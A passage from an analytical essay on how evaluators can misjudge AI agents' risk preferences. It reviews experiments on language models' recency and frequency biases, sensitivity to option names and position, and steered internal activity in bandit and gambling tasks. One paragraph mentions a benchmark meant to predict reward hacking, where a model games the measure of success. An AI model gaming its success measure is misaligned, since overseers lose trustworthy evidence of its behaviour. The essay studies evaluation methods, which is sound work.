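| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 49% |
| People | 71% | 28% |

The choices in both columns go against expected value, and in most cases the models strayed further from it than people did. The models took the gamble with a rare disaster and mostly passed up the gamble with a rare prize. Both patterns fit underweighting of rare events, while a liking for risk would not explain the second.

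Too few draws can't explain the results here, though they were part of the cause in the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues. Every player saw what option B paid in all hundred rounds, which included ten rare outcomes on average.

The task's difficulty explains more of the models' choices, but not all of them. The risky option's payoffs have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and its average differs from zero by only 0.1. By the formula used earlier for the Iowa decks, a player would need about 4 × 3.3²/0.1², or 4,356 rounds, to tell reliably which option is better. A hundred rounds are far too few, and a player who chose wrongly every time in Task 1 would lose only about 10 points in total. But a player who averaged all the outcomes so far would take the risky option in Task 1 about half the time. The models took it 74% to 90% of the time, so something in their learning or their utility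 must have favoured it.

### How a short memory produces a false utility

An agent with linear utility, for which a 10-point loss is ten times as bad as a 1-point loss, might average the last *k* outcomes of the risky option and take that option whenever the average is above zero. For any *k* up to ten, a single loss in Task 1 outweighs all the gains the agent remembers, so it takes the risky option only when the last *k* outcomes include no loss, which happens with probability 0.9^*k*. In Task 2, it takes the risky option whenever it remembers at least one prize, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^*k*.

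| Outcomes remembered (*k*) | Task 1: risky option | Task 2: risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 6 | 53% | 47% |
| 7 | 48% | 52% |

With a memory of up to six outcomes, the agent goes against expected value more often than not in both tasks. A memory of three almost exactly reproduces the human rates of 71% and 28%. Somewhat longer memories can have the same effect. With twelve outcomes in memory, eleven gains outweigh one loss, so the agent takes the risky option 66% of the time in Task 1.

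Now suppose an analyst sees only how often the agent took each option. The analyst assumes that it has learned the odds and fits a common form of utility, in which a gain of *x* points is worth *x*^*a* and a loss of *x* points is worth −*x*^*a*. If *a* is 1, utility is linear. If *a* is smaller, the agent has diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a 10-point loss hurts less than ten times as much as a 1-point loss. The risky option in Task 1 is then worth

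0.9 × 1^*a* − 0.1 × 10^*a* = 0.9 − 0.1 × 10^*a*

This is positive only if 10^*a* is less than 9, so *a* must be below 0.954. An analyst who sees the agent take the risky option most of the time has to conclude that its sensitivity diminishes. Allowing for random errors does not change this, because such errors can pull the rate of risky choices towards one half but not past it.

The estimate also makes the agent look more like the artificial player that counted losses in the Iowa task. At *a* = 0, only the number of gains and losses matters, not their size. But the imagined agent gives every amount its full weight and just has very few amounts to add up.

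Task 2 seems to confirm the analyst's mistake. Its risky option is worth 0.1 × 10^*a* − 0.9, which is negative for the same values of *a*, those below 0.954. Together, the two tasks rule out a simpler utility in which every loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain, because taking the risky option in Task 1 requires λ to be below 0.9, while refusing it in Task 2 requires λ to be above 1.11. A careful analyst would therefore reject the loss weight and become more confident in diminishing sensitivity, although that explanation is equally wrong.

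Horowitz and Plonsky did not estimate utilities, and their warning is about using language models to simulate people. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), who do estimate models' preferences, point out in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that researchers who assume perfect utility maximisation may attribute a model's decision errors to its preferences.

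### What the latest outcome reveals

The order of the choices can distinguish the two explanations. In Task 1, an agent that remembers three outcomes takes the risky option 81% of the time after a gain and never in the three rounds after a loss. An agent that has learned the odds and has diminishing sensitivity may also take it 73% of the time overall, but its rate should be the same after gains and losses.

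Horowitz and Plonsky compared each player's choices with those of an imaginary "recency player", which always takes the option that paid more in the previous round. On average across four tasks, the models' choices matched the recency player's 78% to 91% of the time, and people's matched 67% of the time.

Some of these matches are due to chance. In Task 1, the recency player takes the risky option in about 90% of rounds, and so did GPT-4o mini in the list format. They would therefore agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time even if the model ignored the latest outcome. The next table compares the actual matches with baselines calculated this way.

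| Player | Task 1: match | Task 1: expected by luck | Task 2: match | Task 2: expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, list | 81% | 69% | 93% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 94% | 78% | 96% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini, list | 98% | 82% | 76% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 91% | 76% | 56% | 51% |
| People | 67% | 67% | 69% | 68% |

With one exception in Task 2, the models matched the recency player much more often than chance would predict, whereas people barely exceeded the baseline. The same figures imply that in Task 1 the models took the risky option about 81% to 99% of the time after a gain, but only about 5% to 15% of the time after a loss. Horowitz and Plonsky found that this reaction had almost disappeared two rounds after the rare outcome. A stable tolerance for 10-point losses would not disappear for one round after each loss and then return.

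Task 4 shows the recency effect even more clearly. In each round, either option A paid 6 points and option B paid nothing, or B paid 9 and A paid nothing, each half the time. The two options won equally often, so a player who ignored the latest outcome would choose the last winner in 50% of rounds. People chose it in 58% of rounds, and the models in 87% to 100%. Three of the four combinations of model and format chose the better option, B, only 50% to 53% of the time. An analyst who saw only these rates would report that the models were indifferent between averages of 3 and 4.5 points, although they were usually choosing whichever option had just won.

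### Where a one-round memory fits badly

GPT-4o mini's choices in Task 2 do not fit this account. A player who follows the latest outcome should take the risky option 10% of the time. In the chat format, GPT-4o mini took it 49% of the time, and its choices matched that player's barely more often than chance.

Another rule, "win-stay, lose-shift", matched 92% of those choices. A player using it repeats a choice after a positive payoff and otherwise switches, whatever the other option would have given. In Task 2, option A always gives 0, so the player leaves it after one round. Option B usually loses a point, which sends the player back to A, and the player stays with B only after the rare prize. Each round on B therefore leads to an average of 0.9 rounds on A, so B's share is 1/1.9, or 53%, close to the observed 49%. A model following this rule would switch away from any option that gives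 zero, so its near-even split would not show indifference between a sure zero and a gamble, though an analyst might read it that way.

In the list format, the same model took the risky option 33% of the time. Win-stay, lose-shift matched only 44% of these choices, and a one-round memory again predicts a risky-choice rate of 10%. A memory of four outcomes would predict 34%, but the models' reactions to rare outcomes did not last that long. The GPT models also tended to choose whichever option came first in the text, which may have moved the average closer to 50%.

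Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes used more than the latest round. In Task 3, option B gave 8 points whenever option A gave 6, and otherwise both gave nothing. When shown the full list, the model chose B 96% of the time, compared with 91% for people and 67% for the same model in the chat format. In the list format, it also improved steadily during Tasks 3 and 4. The evidence therefore supports a strong influence of recent outcomes in most cases, but not a single memory length for language models.

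### People reach similar rates by another route

People reacted to the latest outcome, even though their average match with the recency player suggests that they ignored it. In Task 1, people who had just taken the risky option left it 33% of the time after a 10-point loss and 22% of the time after a gain. People who had just taken the safe option switched to the risky one 58% of the time after seeing it lose and 48% of the time after seeing it gain. Horowitz and Plonsky call this pattern "surprise triggers change". The two reactions partly cancel out in an average, so an analyst looking for recency has to separate the rounds by the player's previous choice.

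People's sensitivity to a rare outcome also rises and falls over many rounds. In both tasks it was lowest three rounds after the outcome, and people then behaved as if the outcome were becoming more likely to return. In earlier studies, sensitivity peaked 12 to 15 rounds after the outcome. None of the models reproduced this pattern, and none switched merely because an outcome was surprising.

*Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* develops one explanation, which is that people look for patterns in the sequence and consult only the past rounds that seem relevant. This also leaves them with a small sample, but not necessarily the latest one. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* reports that rare losses produce the wave only when people see what both options paid.

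The test can miss an agent that relies on small samples that are not recent. An agent that draws three outcomes at random from its whole memory would, late in a game, take the risky option in Task 1 about 73% of the time, as often as an agent that remembers only the last three. But the latest outcome would seldom be among the three drawn, so the agent's choices would hardly depend on it. The absence of strong dependence on the latest outcome therefore does not show that utility is the cause, although its presence is good evidence that a learning rule is at work.

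Psychologists have disagreed over this in human data. Spektor and Wulff (2021), in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, reanalysed the choices of 246 people in a laboratory version of reckless behaviour such as texting while driving. In one condition, a safe option always gave 0.6 points. A riskier option gave 1.2 points 97% of the time, and the riskiest gave 1.5 points 94% of the time. Otherwise, people who chose either of these lost 20 points in what the researchers called an accident. The expected values of the three options were 0.60, 0.56 and 0.21 points.

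They fitted a learning rate for each person, like the φ in the model of the Iowa task. For 32% of people it was at least 0.85, so only the last one or two outcomes counted. Their odds of choosing the safe option rose by a factor of 2.59 immediately after an accident, but the effect was gone a round later. In the conditions with a tax on the moderately risky option, these people averaged 3.08 accidents, compared with 1.82 for people with low learning rates.

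Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, reanalysed the same data with a model in which people consult a few random memories. It predicted the choices of 64% of the participants better. They measured recency as how much more often people chose an option after it had given the best payoff than after it had not. The median difference was 0.16, whereas the recency model predicted 0.41. They also found that people repeated their previous choice about 80% of the time, and showed in simulations that a recency model gives misleading estimates if it leaves out this habit.

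The two explanations differ on which past outcomes people use. In both, people take reckless risks because accidents carry too little weight in their evidence, so they could take these risks even if they mind accidents as much as others do.

### Newer models and other learning rules

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash are small models by current standards, and later experiments have found other learning rules, some nearly the opposite of recency. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 choose between two planets a hundred times and showed them only the chosen planet's reward. When both planets gave 100 gold coins a quarter of the time, the models at their least random setting made at least 80% of their choices on a single planet in 90% to 97% of runs, and they switched after only 3% to 9% of failures.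 People in an earlier study had divided their choices evenly.

The fitted learning rates were low and the choices almost deterministic, which is enough to keep an agent choosing the same planet. Suppose an agent starts with an estimate of zero for both planets and always chooses the one with the higher estimate. After the first planet gives a reward once, its estimate is above zero. Later failures lower that estimate but never bring it back to zero, and the other planet's estimate stays at zero because the agent never visits it.

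An analyst who watched one run would report a strong preference for one planet. This mistake is easier to catch here than in Task 1, because the favourite changed between runs. Averaged over all runs, the models split their choices almost evenly, leaning somewhat towards the planet the instructions named first. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports similar behaviour in agents that delegated work to one of two peers over 50 rounds. Within the first few rounds, they settled on one peer, often the worse one, and kept choosing it.

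Models that reason at length before answering seem to weigh evidence more evenly. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, gave people and models four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time, and the others showed red half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to name the unusual button. The researchers fitted a memory parameter that is positive when recent evidence counts most, negative when early evidence counts most, and zero when all evidence counts equally.

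Weak performers included both forgetful and stubborn models. Extended reasoning usually moved the parameter closer to zero. Ge and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models stayed fairly close to expected payoff when given a list of past outcomes. But the presses in Guiomar and colleagues' game earned nothing, so the game does not measure how a model treats losses.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, shows that a recent failure can still sway some current models through their own notes. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, chose between two tools for a routine job. Each model saw a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, in which the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. It also learned that the better tool had just failed by chance. The models chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note in memory,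 and 11.6% of the time when the note was a lesson that the same model had written after the failure.

The models differed widely around that average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading its own lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Most of the effect came from cases in which the log had no note that failures were independent, so a model could reasonably suspect that the better tool had developed a fault. When the log included that note, the effect was smaller but did not disappear.

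An observer who saw such a model pick the worse tool might suspect a hidden preference for it, when the cause was one unlucky run that the model had turned into advice. However, the study measured a single choice between tools that differ in reliability, not repeated choices with a rare large loss. None of these newer experiments includes such a loss, so they do not show whether current models would repeat the 2024 pattern in Task 1.

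### What "tolerates rare disasters" would mean

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) builds risk profiles of AI models and announces plans to test whether they predict violations of alignment protocols or reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success. The benchmark uses only bets with even odds, so it does not test how models treat rare events. Testing whether an agent accepts a small chance of disaster in return for steady gains would require something more like Task 1.

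Suppose the evaluator runs Task 1 on an agent with linear utility and a memory of three outcomes. The agent takes the risky option 73% of the time, and the evaluator fits a utility function with diminishing sensitivity, with *a* = 0.9. According to that function, the agent would refuse the risky option if the loss were larger than 9^(1/0.9), or about 11.5 points. This makes the agent look safer than it is, because it would still take the option 73% of the time if the loss were 10,000 points, since it forgets each loss after three rounds.

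If the same agent could read the odds before choosing, the error would be in the opposite direction. The agent would calculate an expected value of −0.1 and refuse the original gamble, although the fitted utility predicts that it will accept. The evaluator's report would therefore overstate the agent's willingness to gamble when the odds are known and understate it in repeated decisions with larger losses.

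The form of the feedback can even reverse an agent's apparent attitude to risk. Suppose an agent compares only the latest outcome it has seen from each option. If it sees both payoffs in every round, it takes the risky option in Task 1 90% of the time. If it sees only the payoff of the option it chose, it takes the risky option until the first loss and then avoids it for good, because it never sees another gain there. It would then take the risky option in about ten rounds out of a hundred. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) develops a formal theory of such effects, in which a risk-neutral learner can come to look risk-averse or risk-seeking. In that theory, too, information about the option not taken increases risk taking.

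The behaviour is still dangerous, because an agent that forgets disasters can cause as many of them as one that does not mind them. People can also behave dangerously in this way without any unusual taste for harm. *Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making* connects people's tendency to act as if "it won't happen to me" with the need to enforce safety rules at work. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes how a physician with long experience may still be too relaxed about a rare harm, because a few recent cases influence the physician more than the many earlier ones.

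Choices like those in Task 1 are therefore evidence that the agent will keep taking such gambles where it learns from similar feedback, but they do not show what it would accept if it knew the odds. A developer would need to change the goals of an agent that does not mind disasters, but give a forgetful one a better way of using its record. Displaying the record may not be enough. In the list format, GPT-4o mini had every past loss in its prompt and still took the risky option 90% of the time in Task 1.

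## The view that the human confound is the wrong warning for AI agents

GPT-4o mini's failure to use a complete list of past losses may reflect the limits of one small model from 2024. A person playing the Iowa task relies on memory and a feeling for which decks are dangerous. A language model can have every past card in its context, the text it reads before each choice, and can add up the amounts. If it does, it doesn't share the human weakness behind the Iowa confound. Language models also have distortions of their own, such as copying whichever action appears most often in their context, and an evaluator who checks only for loss counting will miss these.

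### Agents that can add up the record

To test how well models use a full record, Ge and colleagues gave 20 language models and 360 people the same three pairs of gambles, sometimes with the odds written out and sometimes as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Each pair appeared both as gains and, with the signs reversed, as losses. Every model answered every version ten times. The researchers compared the choices with those of an imaginary player who always takes the option with the higher expected value.

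| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values | Pays more often | Draws needed from each option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 | B | about 132,000 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 | B | 64 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 | B | about 2,800 |

The last column applies the formula used earlier for the Iowa decks. The pairs also happen to separate value from frequency. Option B pays more often in all three pairs, so a player who only counted wins would always take B and disagree with the expected-value player on pairs 1 and 2.

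The choices of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with those of the expected-value player. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models, which lack that training, and 0.14 for people. The human figure is probably so low because the researchers picked pairs on which people tend to depart from expected value.

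Lists changed the choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 only modestly, those of Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, and those of conversational models a great deal. When Ge and colleagues fitted a model of choice to the answers based on lists, the three reasoning models' estimated sensitivity to amounts and to probabilities was between 0.98 and 1.01, where 1 means no distortion. An agent would produce such figures if it added up its list, but not if it neglected rare outcomes.

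Smaller open-weight reasoning models did worse, and nearly all of them moved sharply away from expected value when they had to work from lists of payoffs. Some of that shift doesn't indicate distortion, because even a model that added the payoffs perfectly would sometimes choose differently from one that knew the odds. A list of 20 payoffs omits the $7 prize in pair 3 about 12% of the time, and 100 payoffs reliably show which option has the higher expected value only in pair 2.

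People's choices moved closer to expected value when they saw lists. This complicates the contrast between machine records and human memory, because these people also had the record in front of them. People may struggle with the Iowa task partly because they have no list to consult.

The study supplied the histories, so no model had to explore, a limit that matters more for bandit tasks. After eight cards from deck B, a player has won $800 and, even with a perfect record of those draws, has no evidence of the penalty on the ninth.

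Guiomar and colleagues divided the success that players lost in their four-button game into sampling loss, from pressing uninformative buttons, and inference loss, from drawing the wrong conclusion from their presses. Extended reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 percentage points on average, but sampling loss by only 3.0. Several models with extended reasoning matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model had a higher sampling loss than people did, and the difference was significant in all but one condition. The argument from the full record therefore applies to drawing conclusions but not to exploring, which a bandit task also requires.

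### Copying the most frequent action

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes a "frequency bias", a tendency to repeat the action that appears most often in the context, even if that action has earned low rewards. This is easy to confuse with a liking for frequent gains, but it depends on how often the agent has already chosen an option, not on how often that option has produced a gain.

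The researchers measured frequency bias in Gemma2, a family of open models, using a bandit task with ten buttons. A random player first produced a history of two to ten steps. The researchers then repeated the last action in that history up to a hundred times and recorded which button the model chose next. They counted a choice of the repeated button as frequency bias only when the model had passed over a better button that was already in its context. The version with 2 billion parameters chose the repeated button 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the version with 27 billion.

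Schmied and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text. They therefore fine-tuned the small model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the reasoning and choices that earn reward. This reduced the share of copied choices from 70% to 35% when the history contained up to ten repetitions, but the share remained high after many repetitions. In the histories with up to ten repetitions, the share of choices going to the best button seen so far rose only from 22% to 30%, while the share going to the remaining buttons rose from 8% to 35%. This suggests that the model had mainly learned to try other buttons.

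An imaginary agent copies its own past choices and ignores payoffs. It tries each of two options once, then picks each option with a probability equal to that option's share of its past choices. Over the next hundred choices, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely, a standard result for the process known as Pólya's urn. In 42% of runs, the agent therefore picks one option at least 80 times. An evaluator who watched one such run would report a clear preference, as with the models that kept choosing one planet.

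In an ordinary game, copying can also add to the Iowa confound. An agent that stays with deck B after each early win fills its context with choices of deck B. A copying habit could then keep it choosing that deck after the penalties begin, and its choices would look like indifference to rare losses. Schmied and colleagues could isolate the habit only because they wrote the repetitions into the history themselves.

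The 27-billion-parameter model had a different problem, which the researchers call greediness. It settled on the best of the buttons it had tried, and after 50 presses it had tried only 65% of the ten buttons on average. The researchers then asked it to calculate each button's value under UCB, a standard bandit algorithm. UCB adds a bonus to the averages of buttons with few trials, so untried buttons come first. The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Yet after a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried.

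This is a problem for the argument that agents can add up their records, because an agent can get the sum right and still ignore it when choosing. But when the researchers made the model try every button once at the start, it used the information reasonably well and nearly matched UCB.

Training can also make it harder to tell whether an agent chooses an option to learn about it or because it likes it. When Schmied and colleagues added an extra point in training for each new button tried, the share of buttons tried rose from 50% to 70%. If an agent trained this way passes up a good option for a new one, that single choice would not show whether it is gathering information or has come to value novelty.

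### Names that sway choices

Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, changed only what the options were called. Three models each made ten choices among options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The names were random strings such as "f4tjo5", names that indicated a rank, or names that drew on general knowledge. Helpful names matched the rewards, and misleading names swapped the best and worst options. The paper presented the same choices as a plain bandit task, as planting crops in fields, or as recommending clothes for a given climate.

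The table gives each model's regret as a share of the largest possible regret, so 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. In these versions, each option's payoff never changed. A player who tries all three options once and then stays with the best has a regret of (25 + 50)/500 = 0.15, which is also UCB's score.

| Model and task | Type of meaningful name | Random names | Helpful names | Misleading names |
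|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, crops | Rank | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B, clothes | Rank | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, crops | Rank | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, clothes | Rank | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, crops | Rank | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, clothes | Rank | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, clothes | Garment | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

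OLMo's score of 1.00 means it chose the worst option on every choice in all ten runs, so it got no information about the rewards of the other two. Gemini ignored most of the names, perhaps because its reasoning had no length limit, while the other two models had only 150 tokens (words or parts of words) for each decision. But Gemini did worse in the last row, where its knowledge of clothes was relevant and the misleading version might give a heavy parka the highest reward in warm weather.

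It is reasonable to start with the option called "highest", as most people probably would, but it is an error never to check whether the name is accurate. When Austin and colleagues warned Qwen3-32B that names might mislead and told it to explore, its regret in the clothes task with misleading ranks fell from 0.90 to 0.19. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences in these figures mean little, but the effect of misleading rank names on Qwen and OLMo is far too large to be noise.

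Another of their findings makes the Iowa confound relevant again. They lowered every average reward by 100, which left the gaps between the options unchanged. OLMo's regret with misleading ranks then fell from 1.00 to 0.38 in the clothes task, and from 0.79 to 0.28 in the plain bandit task. A negative result made the model much more likely to try another option.

In a separate test, the researchers forced the first choice and varied its reward between −2 and 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch when the reward was negative, but the size of the reward had no consistent effect. The artificial player that counted losses in the Iowa task reacted to the sign of an outcome in the same way. However, the test covers only the response to a single result, so it does not show how a model weighs many small gains against one large loss.

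### Where the comparison with human players fails

The difference in memory between humans and AI agents weakens the Iowa warning most, but only if the agent has the whole record and uses it. In the crop task with random names, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.38 when it saw the raw list of its results, and 0.15 when it saw the number of trials and the average for each option. With the raw list, it tried only two of the three options on average. The list had at most nine results, so the difficulty was in using them rather than storing them. Nakayashiki's experiment with self-written lessons suggests that an agent working from its own notes instead of a full record is closer to the human case.

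The next difference is affect. A person may avoid a deck because losing feels bad, and how bad it feels may depend more on whether they lost than on how much. Marks and Vollberg (2026, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*) asked nine post-trained models (text predictors further trained to act as assistants) to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. When the models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, the ratings followed a curve like *x*^*a* with *a* between 0.01 and 0.37. At the low end of that range, a small loss gets nearly as bad a rating as a large one.

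An agent that chose by these ratings would have a severe form of the Iowa problem. With *a* = 0.1 and equal weight on gains and losses, deck B is worth 0.9 × 100^0.1 − 0.1 × 1,150^0.1 = 1.22 and deck D is worth 0.9 × 50^0.1 − 0.1 × 200^0.1 = 1.16, so the agent would prefer deck B even though it loses money on average.

Five of the nine models chose mostly in line with expected value, taking a gamble in at least 94% of trials when it had the higher expected value and in at most 10% when it had the lower. For the two models that Marks and Vollberg studied most closely, a choice model based on each model's own ratings did not reliably explain its choices better than one based on the amounts of money. These two models' ratings also became almost proportional to the amounts when they rated many outcomes in one prompt. These results weaken the part of the warning that rests on feelings about losses,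 but the gambles had even odds and written payoffs, so the experiment involved neither rare losses nor learning.

Affect in a model might also take forms other than a reported feeling. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write about two meaningless "zones". They then had each model reprocess the finished text while they added a pattern of internal activity to the passages about one zone. The pattern came from the difference between passages about states such as contentment and passages about states such as dread. After switching the pattern off, they asked the model to choose a zone. In five of seven open-weight models, the positive pattern reliably made the model more likely to choose that zone and the negative one made it less likely, although the visible text was identical.

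If losing points produced similar activity, an agent might avoid a frequently losing option for a reason that its transcript doesn't show. Berg and Kaiser cite a study in which activity from rewarded and punished runs of a neutral task aligned with positive and negative emotion concepts. Their own experiment imposed the activity from outside, so it does not show that ordinary losses have this effect. The pattern also changed the models' predictions about a person who had visited neither zone, so it seems to work more like an estimate of how good the zone is than like the memory of a feeling. A misplaced estimate is a fault in the agent's learning rather than part of its utility.

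The warning that replaces the human one is that an AI agent may already know the published task. A model that recognises the four decks could choose C and D from the start without learning anything from the cards. It could also imitate the people it has read about and favour deck B. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this kind of effect with classic experiments, including Asch's study of conformity, in which a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer about the lengths of lines. gpt-oss-120B followed the group 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and never when it didn't. In some replies it stated the correct answer and then overrode it. The rate was 39.2% when the prompt named the experiment but used invented symbols in place of the lines. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

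Other evidence suggests that recognition often matters less. In *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, models tried to name the source paper from the experimental materials. Open-weight models gave an exact match in 0.11% of attempts and proprietary models in 3.26%, and recognising a study did not seem to affect how closely a model's answers fitted human data. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), rewording the materials or removing identifying details changed the match with human results by at most 5.2 percentage points. On one vignette, two models reproduced the human effect almost perfectly, although one identified the source in every run and the other in 5% of runs.

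A model that can't name a paper may still remember which Iowa decks are good, so low rates of recognition are only mildly reassuring. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that prior exposure also affects people's results on cognitive tests. An evaluation with invented options and new payoffs mostly avoids this problem.

Sensitivity to names and position also replaces the human confound as the main thing to warn about, although the response to negative rewards strengthens the human warning. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions from the first position through to the last. When the prompt included five solved examples, this changed the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B by up to 57 percentage points and that of GPT-5.2 by up to 2. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 21 points even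 when it was told to think step by step. Position had almost no effect on models that reasoned at length. Ge and colleagues likewise found that the order of the gambles strongly influenced conversational models but hardly affected reasoning models.

An agent that ignores the order of options on questions with a right answer may still be swayed by it when expressing preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that position matters most when two options are close in utility. This follows from the usual formula for the probability of choosing an option, 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is the option's total advantage. Suppose that being first adds 0.5 to an option's worth. If the options are otherwise equal, the first one gets 62% of the choices instead of 50%. If the first option is already better by 4, its share rises only from 98.2% to 98.9%. An evaluator who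 wants to know how much of one outcome an agent would give up for another needs choices near indifference, where position distorts the results most. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) also finds that the preference for early positions grows with the number of options.

Finally, an evaluator can run an AI agent again from the same state, whereas a person comes to a second game with the experience of the first. The evaluator can give a model the same history a thousand times, or change a single past loss in that history to a gain. This weakens the warning more than any difference in the agent's psychology does, because the evaluator can test directly whether a loss, a name or a repeated action changes the next choice. The experiments by Schmied and colleagues and by Berg and Kaiser depended on being able to do this. Berg and Kaiser's experiments also show that the same transcript does not always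 mean the same state, since the models' choices differed when only their internal activity had differed.

Reruns reduce random error but not a consistent bias. The indifferent agent with a bias towards the first option would choose it in about 62% of a thousand reruns, with a margin of error of three points, so the evaluator would precisely measure a preference the agent does not have.

### A different cause can still produce a false utility

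Much of the case against applying the human warning to AI agents is sound. An evaluator who gives a strong reasoning model a full list of outcomes has little reason to expect it to count losses as humans do, and option names, option position and copying may be bigger problems. But the warning was meant to protect an inference about utility, and these problems undermine the same inference.

For example, an analyst who assumes that OLMo had learned the payoffs in its ten runs with misleading rank names must conclude that it prefers 25 points to 75, and would predict that it will choose 25 when shown both amounts. Nothing in the experiment supports that prediction, because the model had never seen the 75. A check for loss counting would have missed this error, because no losses occurred in those runs.

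The format of the payoffs can mislead an evaluator just as much. Ge and colleagues estimated that when the odds were written out, GPT-4.1 chose almost randomly between gambles on losses but fairly decisively between gambles on gains. When the model saw lists of past payoffs instead, the pattern reversed. An evaluator who used only written odds would report that the model cares mainly about gains, while one who used only the lists would report that it cares mainly about losses.

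Defenders of the view can reply that these distortions shrink as models improve. Gemma2's copying fell from 96% to 14% in larger models, and reasoning models hardly react to the order of the gambles. The trend is real, but Guiomar and colleagues found weak sampling even with extended reasoning, which suggests that exploration is improving more slowly. Removing the distortions would also not be enough to reveal an agent's utility.

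GPT-5.1's choices between gambles with written odds matched the expected-value player's almost perfectly, but they still did not determine its utility function. One version of the fitted model put the exponent on amounts at 0.87, which means diminishing sensitivity, and another put it at 1.33, which means increasing sensitivity. Choices between three pairs of gambles are not enough to tell which is right. Even with undistorted probabilities, an agent that values *x* dollars at *x*^*a* makes all the same choices as the expected-value player for any *a* between about 0.73 and 1.24. An agent with *a* = 0.9 would therefore get a perfect score in Ge and colleagues' test with written odds, yet in Horowitz and Plonsky's Task 1 it would knowingly accept the gamble that loses points on average.

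## The view that better design and a model of learning remove the problem

Three pairs of gambles could not determine GPT-5.1's exponent, but an evaluator can choose pairs that would. Similarly, the Iowa confound comes from one table of payoffs and one way of scoring the choices, and an evaluator can replace both. New payoffs can give the decks with higher expected value more frequent losses, and a model of learning can use the order of the choices, which the net score discards. On this view, evaluators should respond to the confound by improving their evaluations, and they can keep inferring utility from repeated choices.

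### Four arms that cross value with frequency

In the Soochow task, Chiu and colleagues made the profitable decks lose often, so no deck was good on both counts or bad on both. Adding the two missing combinations gives four arms such as these:

| Arm | Nine draws in ten | One draw in ten | Expected value | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −17 | +1 | Gain |
| 2 | +1 | −19 | −1 | Gain |
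| 3 | −1 | +19 | +1 | Loss |
| 4 | −3 | +17 | −1 | Loss |

Arm 1, for instance, averages 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 17 = +1. The two outcomes in every arm are 20 points apart, so every arm has a standard deviation of 20 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 6 points. A general dislike of variable payoffs therefore can't explain a preference among the arms. An agent that follows expected value prefers arms 1 and 3, while one that counts wins and losses prefers arms 1 and 2.

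Both agents like arm 1, so a game that offers all four arms may reveal little, because an agent could settle on arm 1 whether it follows value or frequency. Offering two arms at a time is better. The choice between arms 2 and 3 is the most informative, because value favours arm 3 and frequency favours arm 2. However, an agent might choose arm 3 only to avoid a possible 19-point loss on arm 2. The choice between arms 1 and 4 helps check for this, because an agent that considered only the worst outcome would choose arm 4, which neither value nor frequency favours.

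The game also has to be long enough. By the formula used for the Iowa decks, telling arms 2 and 3 apart takes 4 × (6² + 6²)/2² = 72 draws from each, or about 150 rounds if the agent sees only the payoff of the arm it chose. The names of the arms matter too. In *Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave the Iowa task to language models, replacing the deck letters with random three-letter strings and rotating which string had which payoffs. This guards against the models recognizing the task or favoring particular names.

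### Showing the same payoffs in writing

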